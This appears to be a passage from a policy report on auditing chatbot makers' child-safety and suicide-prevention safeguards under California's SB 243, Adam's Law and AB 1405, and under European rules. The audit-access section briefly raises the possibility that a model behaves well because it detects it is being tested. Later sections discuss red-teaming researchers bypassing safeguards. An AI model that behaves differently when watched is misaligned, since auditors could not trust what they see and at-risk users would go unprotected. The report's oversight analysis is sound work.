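Both sets of figures could be accurate. Suppose 0.05% of views, or one in 2,000, show harmful content, and a teenager looks at 1,000 posts a week. If the harmful posts are spread at random, the teenager has a 39% chance of seeing at least one that week (1 − 0.9995^1000). The 0.05% figure would be true, but whether a company deceived anyone by publishing it depends on how parents would interpret it and whether the company knew of a better figure.

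Adam Mosseri's testimony is an even clearer example. Meta's 90% figure for Instagram reminders left out how few accounts had ever set them. Outside testers could not have found this, because the number existed only in Meta's records.

Chatbot makers publish similar figures. If a company says it "sent 10,000 parental alerts", an attorney general should ask how many teenage accounts have a linked parent and how many flagged conversations led to no alert. The attorney general could also ask whether staff proposed publishing those numbers and, if so, who decided against it.

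In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial and resolved claims by nearly every state. It also agreed to add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, which shows that such cases can change a product. The settlement didn't establish that Meta's statements were deceptive, so lawyers in the OpenAI cases can't cite it as a ruling that they were.

### California's published protocols and yearly counts

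Lawsuits reveal records years after the event, whereas California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, makes companies publish some information routinely. It applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems with human-like replies that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts customer service bots, among others. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it could well cover ChatGPT, though a company might argue that a general assistant isn't a companion chatbot.

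An operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including a notice that refers users to a crisis service when they express thoughts of either. It must publish details of the protocol on its website, so outsiders can test whether it follows them. If the protocol calls for a notice whenever a user mentions suicidal thoughts, a tester can check right away whether one appears.

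When operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind that user to take a break, at least once every three hours during a continuing conversation. The Youth AI Safety Institute saw no reminders in three-hour ChatGPT sessions spread over several chats. That could be evidence of a violation, but only if the law covers ChatGPT and a series of separate chats counts as a continuing conversation. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

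From July 1, 2027, operators must report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. They have to state how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts.

The number of referrals will be easy to misread. Take two invented chatbots with 10 million conversations each, of which 10,000 involve a real risk of suicide:

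| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of risky conversations it detects | 90% | 50% |
| Share of other conversations it wrongly flags | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Correct referrals | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Unnecessary referrals | 9,990 | 49,950 |
| Total it would report | 18,990 | 54,950 |

Chatbot B misses half the people at risk but reports almost three times as many referrals. The referral total would not support a newspaper's claim that it is the most caring chatbot or the most dangerous one.

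Companies may also count crisis referrals differently. After Claude's banner appears, it does not appear again for about two hours, so a long crisis might count only once. ChatGPT writes hotline numbers into its replies, so it could produce ten referrals in the same conversation. The total also depends on whether a company counts users only in California or everywhere.

The counts will still be useful. A total of zero would be strong evidence that a safeguard was not running. If the total fell sharply from one year to the next while use did not, that would be a reason to ask what changed. Outsiders can also compare the total with the company's other figures. OpenAI's estimate implies that more than a million people a week show possible signs of suicidal planning, so a worldwide total of 100,000 referrals a year would need explaining. To judge whether the safeguard works, outsiders would also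 need the number of at-risk conversations, the share that got no referral, and some evidence of what users did next.

California legislators have considered requiring more. The version of SB 1119 before an Assembly committee in July 2026 proposed a public system for reporting incidents, and alerts to a linked parent within 12 hours when a child appears to be at substantial risk. OpenAI already aims to alert parents within one hour, so it could meet the proposed limit and still be much slower than its own target.

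### Regulators outside the United States

In October 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent legal notices to four makers of companion chatbots, including Character.AI, requiring them to explain how they protect children from sexual conversations and from content that encourages suicide or self-harm. A company that doesn't answer risks fines of up to A$825,000 a day. The regulator has published summaries of social media companies' answers to earlier notices, which outsiders can compare with the companies' advertising.

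Britain's Ofcom can also demand information under the Online Safety Act, and knowingly giving it false information is a crime. In January 2026, Ofcom began investigating X over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok. The European Commission opened a case on Grok that month under the Digital Services Act. These cases concern images, so they will probably reveal little about how a chatbot responds to a suicidal user.

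Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can demand internal data from very large services, generally those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, once it has formally designated them. Approved researchers can then request data too. In October 2025 the Commission was considering designating ChatGPT, which could make the Act more useful for checking safeguard claims. The Commission keeps a public list of designated services, which anyone planning a request can check first.

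The act also requires services that host users' content to acknowledge reports of illegal content and explain their decisions. OpenAI did not answer 19 of the 20 reports CCDH sent it. That may have breached the act, but it is unsettled whether rules written for content that users post also cover a chatbot's replies, and a harmful reply is not always illegal.

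## Independent audits and what auditors may see

An independent auditor can examine a company's safeguards before anyone sues and without accusing the company of anything. The audit's possible findings depend on audit access, meaning the documents, staff, model, product and logs available to the auditor. California will require audits of the largest chatbots open to children, with the first due by January 2029. The law guarantees auditors access to documents but doesn't mention logs or the model.

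### What each kind of access can answer

| Access | Was the safeguard built? | Was it running for these users? | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Yes, if it has a visible effect | Only for the tester's own accounts | Shows whether replies to testers follow a rule |
| API | Only if the company trained it into the model | No, because the app may use another model | Shows how the model replies without the app |
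| Documents and staff | Usually the best evidence, with dates | Show what the company planned and recorded | Show what the company chose to measure |
| Logs | Yes, from the first recorded use | The best evidence | Can reveal missed cases, but seldom what happened to the person |
| Model internals | Only if it is part of the model | No | Can help explain why replies fail |

Documents can show when OpenAI built ChatGPT's parental alerts, what is supposed to trigger an alert and how quickly it should go out. Staff can say whether reviewers follow the written procedure when they are busy. Only the logs show when a classifier flagged a particular message, when a reviewer opened it and when the alert email went out. Those logs could have settled the dispute between OpenAI and the Youth AI Safety Institute over why more than a dozen test accounts produced no alerts.

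An auditor has to be able to search the logs to find the cases a safeguard missed. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 involves a crisis and the system misses 30% of them. An auditor who reads 10,000 unflagged conversations at random can expect to find 0.3 missed crises, so probably none. Now suppose a search for signs of hopelessness picks out 1% of the unflagged conversations, and these contain 80% of the missed crises. An auditor who reads 10,000 of those can expect to find about 24. A random sample prepared by the company is a poor substitute for letting the auditor run the search.

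Model internals are the numbers that make up a model, together with the model's activity as it writes a reply. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only send prompts and read replies will miss faults that deeper access could reveal. Auditors who examine internals might learn whether a model recognises distress but fails to act on it, or whether it behaves well because it has detected a test. They would need to check banners, alerts and human review separately, because these work outside the model.

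### Adam's Law, from risk assessment to audit

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on September 10, 2026. It had passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. The law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect that definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

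Most of the new duties start on July 1, 2027. From then on, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. It has to summarise the company's test results and describe its methods. A company that used only public benchmarks has to explain why it ran no other tests. The company must also take and document reasonable steps to reduce the risks it found. It can keep the assessment private but must publish a child safety policy.

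A modification is substantial if it "materially changes" how the chatbot works or performs, and the company judges this first. OpenAI thought its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was too subtle to announce. It could easily have decided that the update needed no risk assessment either.

The first audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before launch if the chatbot comes out after that date. The company then needs an audit every two years. It also needs one before releasing a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows a higher risk to children, which gives it an incentive to conclude that the risk has not gone up.

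The auditor must report whether the company "has established and adhered to" policies that comply with the law. The report must describe the measures the company took against each risk and how they were tested. The company then has 30 business days to send a summary to the attorney general and 90 days to post a shorter one on its website. It writes both itself. A responsible officer must confirm that the summary sent to the attorney general is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury.

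The attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause", and the company may black out trade secrets and private information. The attorney general must keep the report confidential but can use it to enforce the law. Outsiders can help by supplying the cause. If a company's public summary describes a working crisis notice and testers find that it often fails to appear, the testers can send the attorney general both the summary and their results.

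If a company receives its first report on the last permitted day, the public may see nothing until April 1, 2029, almost four years after Adam Raine's death. Between October 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI published system cards for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. With audits only every two years, a report could describe a model that few people still use, so the summary should list the versions the auditor examined and give the dates.

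SB 1119 also seems to leave a gap between the old duties and the new ones. It removes SB 243's special protections for known minors, including the break reminder every three hours, but most of the replacements don't apply until July. If the removal takes effect with the rest of the law on January 1, 2027, a tester who sees no break reminder that spring won't have found a violation of either law.

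### Which chatbots escape the audit

Until 2032, the audit requirement doesn't apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. OpenAI, Google and Meta earn far more than that, but many smaller companion apps probably don't, including some that teenagers use specifically for emotional support.

The law also partly exempts companies that don't allow children to use their chatbots. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that Anthropic negotiated an exemption because it does not allow users under 18. Such a company must still determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, but it doesn't need an audit, so nobody independent has to check whether its method works. A company whose rules ban minors could therefore avoid the audit even if its chatbot wrongly lets in thousands of 14-year-olds.

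The audit also excludes safeguards for adults, unless a company chooses to apply the children's protections to everyone. An audit under this law would not have examined how ChatGPT treated Allan Brooks, an adult.

### Which of two audit sections applies

SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section. The second applies if AB 1405, a separate bill that sets up a state register of AI auditors, becomes law by January 1, 2027. Otherwise, the first applies. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records the bill as signed into law on September 9, 2026. Ordinary California laws signed in September take effect the following January 1, so the second version should apply.

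The two versions give auditors the same access to documents. The first also has its own rules on independence and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The second leaves independence to AB 1405, under which auditors can't check their own work, have a financial interest that would impair their judgment, or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. AB 1405 requires a signed statement that the auditor followed its rules but doesn't mention perjury.

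The two laws' dates leave a gap in the independence rules. AB 1405 requires auditors to register from January 1, 2029, and its detailed rules bind registered auditors. The first child safety audits are due by the same day. A company could therefore hire an unregistered auditor in 2028, and the only independence rule that applied under either law would be that the auditor must be "independent". An accounting firm would still have to follow its profession's rules. The state could close most of the gap by opening the register early and encouraging auditors to join.

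AB 1405 has one very useful rule about access, which requires a registered auditor's report to describe any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access available. If a company refused to open its logs, the auditor should disclose that in the report. But Adam's Law does not require the company to include those gaps in its summary for the attorney general or the public, so outsiders should ask specifically for that part of the report.

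### Documents, and perhaps logs

Under Adam's Law, auditors get "all documentation reasonably necessary" for their work, but the law does not define documentation. An auditor could argue that it includes logs, because there is no other reliable way to check whether a company followed its crisis protocol. The company could reply that logs are data rather than documentation, and that a monthly table of alerts is enough. The law does not expressly give auditors the right to search conversations, question staff or test the model.

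An auditor who sees only documents can usually tell whether a safeguard exists, but it is harder to tell how it operates. Suppose a company's records show that it sent 10,000 alerts in a year, each within an hour of a flag. The auditor could confirm that the company followed its procedure for those 10,000 conversations without knowing how many serious conversations raised no flag. To judge effectiveness, the auditor would have to rely on the company's own tests, which involve the same choices of prompts, graders and denominators that make system cards hard to interpret.

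Auditors can open test accounts without special permission, and an auditor who had tested ChatGPT this way might have discovered the three-hour delay before alerts start working. But the law doesn't require such tests, and an auditor on a fixed fee may skip them.

A company may also stop the auditor from taking notes, copying material or removing it from the premises. These limits are reasonable for children's conversations and for the exact threshold of a classifier. They are much less reasonable for a table of monthly counts, because an auditor without a copy can't easily recheck a calculation or compare the counts with next year's. The company could protect the sensitive material and still allow these checks by having the auditor work on a secure computer at its offices and letting the auditor keep a copy of the totals.

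Adam's Law may help lawyers more than auditors. When a company has notified a parent of an imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, or knows that a child died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must preserve the conversations that indicate the risk. It must keep them in an exportable form for at least three years and can't delete the account during that time. Parents can also request the child's data under existing privacy law. Adam Raine's parents had his transcripts, but other families may not have their child's.

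The wording refers to records of conversations but doesn't clearly cover other important records, such as classifier scores or the name of the model that wrote each reply. It also applies only to cases the company knows about, so conversations that the company's systems missed could be deleted unless someone reports the harm in time.

In an imminent crisis, a company can meet its duty by either notifying a linked parent or giving the child a direct connection to a crisis line. This duty is narrower than the one described in Lecher (2026), *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, which says companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. If the company chooses the crisis line, it may not have given the "notice" that triggers preservation. A court or the attorney general may have to decide whether it has.

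### How the audit clauses changed

Early versions of California's SB 243 required a third-party audit. According to a letter from the industry group TechNet, reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed the requirement after companies explained the costs and the risk to confidential information. Other changes also weakened the bill. CalMatters reported that child-safety groups turned against it, while the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which had opposed it, ended up supporting it. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called the result "basically a Nothing Burger", as quoted in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*.

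Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot initiative that would have required independent audits of AI tools for young people, according to PYMNTS's *California Tops States for AI and Social Platforms Accountability Rules*. In early 2026 it joined OpenAI in proposing a new measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act*. Other advocates objected that a company should not write its own regulations, and the two organizations put the measure on hold. SB 1119 built on the measure's framework.

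| | Ballot measure, early 2026 | SB 1119 in June 2026 | Adam's Law as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often | Every year | Every year | Every two years, and before some riskier updates |
| Tests of the chatbot's replies | Required, through test accounts | Left to the attorney general's rules | Not mentioned |
| Users' real conversations | Auditors may not require them | Left to the attorney general's rules | Not mentioned |
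| What the attorney general gets | The full report | The full report | A summary, or the full report for cause |
| What researchers get | Anonymised, combined audit data | Anonymised, combined audit data | Nothing |
| What the public gets | Summaries of audits and a yearly report | A yearly report | The company's short summary |

The measure that OpenAI co-sponsored was stronger on audits in most respects than the law the company welcomed in September. It would have required auditors to test the product and let researchers compare results across companies. Its weak point was that it banned any requirement to give auditors real conversations. They would have had to judge effectiveness from test accounts and combined figures, which is a poor way to find missed crises.

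The ballot measure was weaker in other ways. Its definition of severe harm covered physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence, but not psychological harm. Only the attorney general could have enforced its new safety rules, with fines of up to $1,000 for an ordinary violation. Under Adam's Law, prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue if a failure of the crisis protocol, default settings or content rules harms a child, but they can't sue over a missing audit.

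The June version would also have let the attorney general share audit reports with researchers who agreed to keep them confidential. That would have been a fair compromise between publishing trade secrets and showing independent experts nothing. It is not clear who wanted this provision removed. OpenAI told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved" in the negotiations, and her source could not say which points were the most contentious.

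### The case for and against compulsory audits

Supporters want a check that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy told the Assembly committee that the bill "creates a real system of accountability". Adam's parents called the law "a serious and much needed step forward". An audit also costs a family nothing and can happen before anyone dies. Both are big advantages over a lawsuit.

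TechNet objected that outside audits are expensive, expose sensitive information and "do not necessarily produce better safety outcomes" than good internal testing. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce said European rules had led to a continuous loop of auditing. The Business Software Alliance opposed AB 1405 and a companion law on AI assessments, SB 813, because they would give California its own standards while national and international ones were still being developed, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws.

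The final law addresses much of the opponents' criticism. Even at $1 million each, audits every two years would cost the smallest company covered 0.1% of its revenue. The limits on copying protect confidential information, and a company can reuse a substantially similar audit that it did for another law. The opponents' best point is about outcomes, since even an expensive audit can turn up very little.

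The advocacy groups Children Now and Encode asked legislators to strengthen the bill, and Oakland Privacy wanted it to protect all users. Oakland Privacy also recommended requiring audits every two years instead of yearly, so that change was not simply a concession to industry.

### Who pays the auditor

The company will choose and pay its auditor. AB 1405 states that reasonable payment is not in itself a conflict of interest. But an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the company's next contract, and other companies may be less willing to hire that auditor.

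Financial auditing has long had this problem. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding huge debts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. At publicly traded companies, the act moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. It also barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, made lead partners rotate every five years and created a public board to inspect audits.

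AB 1405 has fewer protections. It does not require rotation or regular inspections, though the state can investigate reported misconduct. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. The state agency that runs the register can adopt further independence standards, so it could bring back the waiting period without a new law.

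Inspections reveal deficiencies in audits that would otherwise go unnoticed, but they don't make audits reliable by themselves. The US board that inspects financial audits found serious deficiencies in 46% of those it inspected in 2023, although it tends to pick risky ones.

The best evidence on auditor payment comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. In the ordinary system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely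 to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't prove that payment alone made the difference. It does suggest that TechNet is right about badly designed audits, but wrong if it means audits in general. The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy, because a second auditor can measure a chimney again but can recheck a chatbot audit only if the company has kept the relevant logs and lets the second auditor see them.

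### Saying how deep an audit went

Two companies could both say they had passed an audit even if one gave auditors its logs and the other gave them only a folder of policies. In January 2026, AVERI, an institute founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed a way to distinguish such audits. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, describes four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is a time-limited audit with fairly limited access, similar to the best outside testing that AI companies already commission. Higher levels require more access and more internal information. At level 4, auditors would check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tried to deceive them.

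Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the baseline for advanced AI developers and level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading ones. A single level would still leave out a lot about an audit of mental-health safeguards, because the auditor might have excellent access to the model and none to the alert system. Giving a level for each safeguard, along with the kinds of access used, would be more informative.

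### Access for people who are not auditors

Outside researchers will still find many of the faults, because they can test whenever a new model comes out. They take a legal risk when they open an account with a false birth date or try to bypass a safeguard, and the company can end the test by closing the account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies to commit not to sue researchers who test in good faith and report responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts for it.

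Companies worry that people with bad intentions would call themselves researchers. An independent body could address this by approving projects or reviewing account suspensions. Tests of crisis safeguards also need a way to stop an invented emergency from reaching the police. Testers could leave a list of their accounts with a university, which would identify an account to the company only if the company was about to call for help. Giving the company the list in advance would let it treat those accounts differently.

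Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a shared centre that passes each report to every developer it may affect. Adam's Law adopts part of this idea. From July 2027, companies must give the public a way to report risks to children, and the attorney general must open a separate channel by January 2028. The June version would also have let people read other reports sent to the company. Without that access, 20 parents could report the same failure and each think it was an isolated case.

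European law gives both auditors and researchers more access. Under the Digital Services Act, the very large services that the European Commission designates must pay for an independent audit every year. They must give the auditors access to relevant data and premises, answer their questions, and publish the audit report with confidential parts removed. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data to study serious risks in the EU, including risks to mental health. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security risk, but it must propose another way to provide the data.

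If the Commission designated a chatbot, a researcher could ask for the monthly share of flagged conversations with under-18s that included a crisis line. Adam's Law doesn't require any company to publish that figure.
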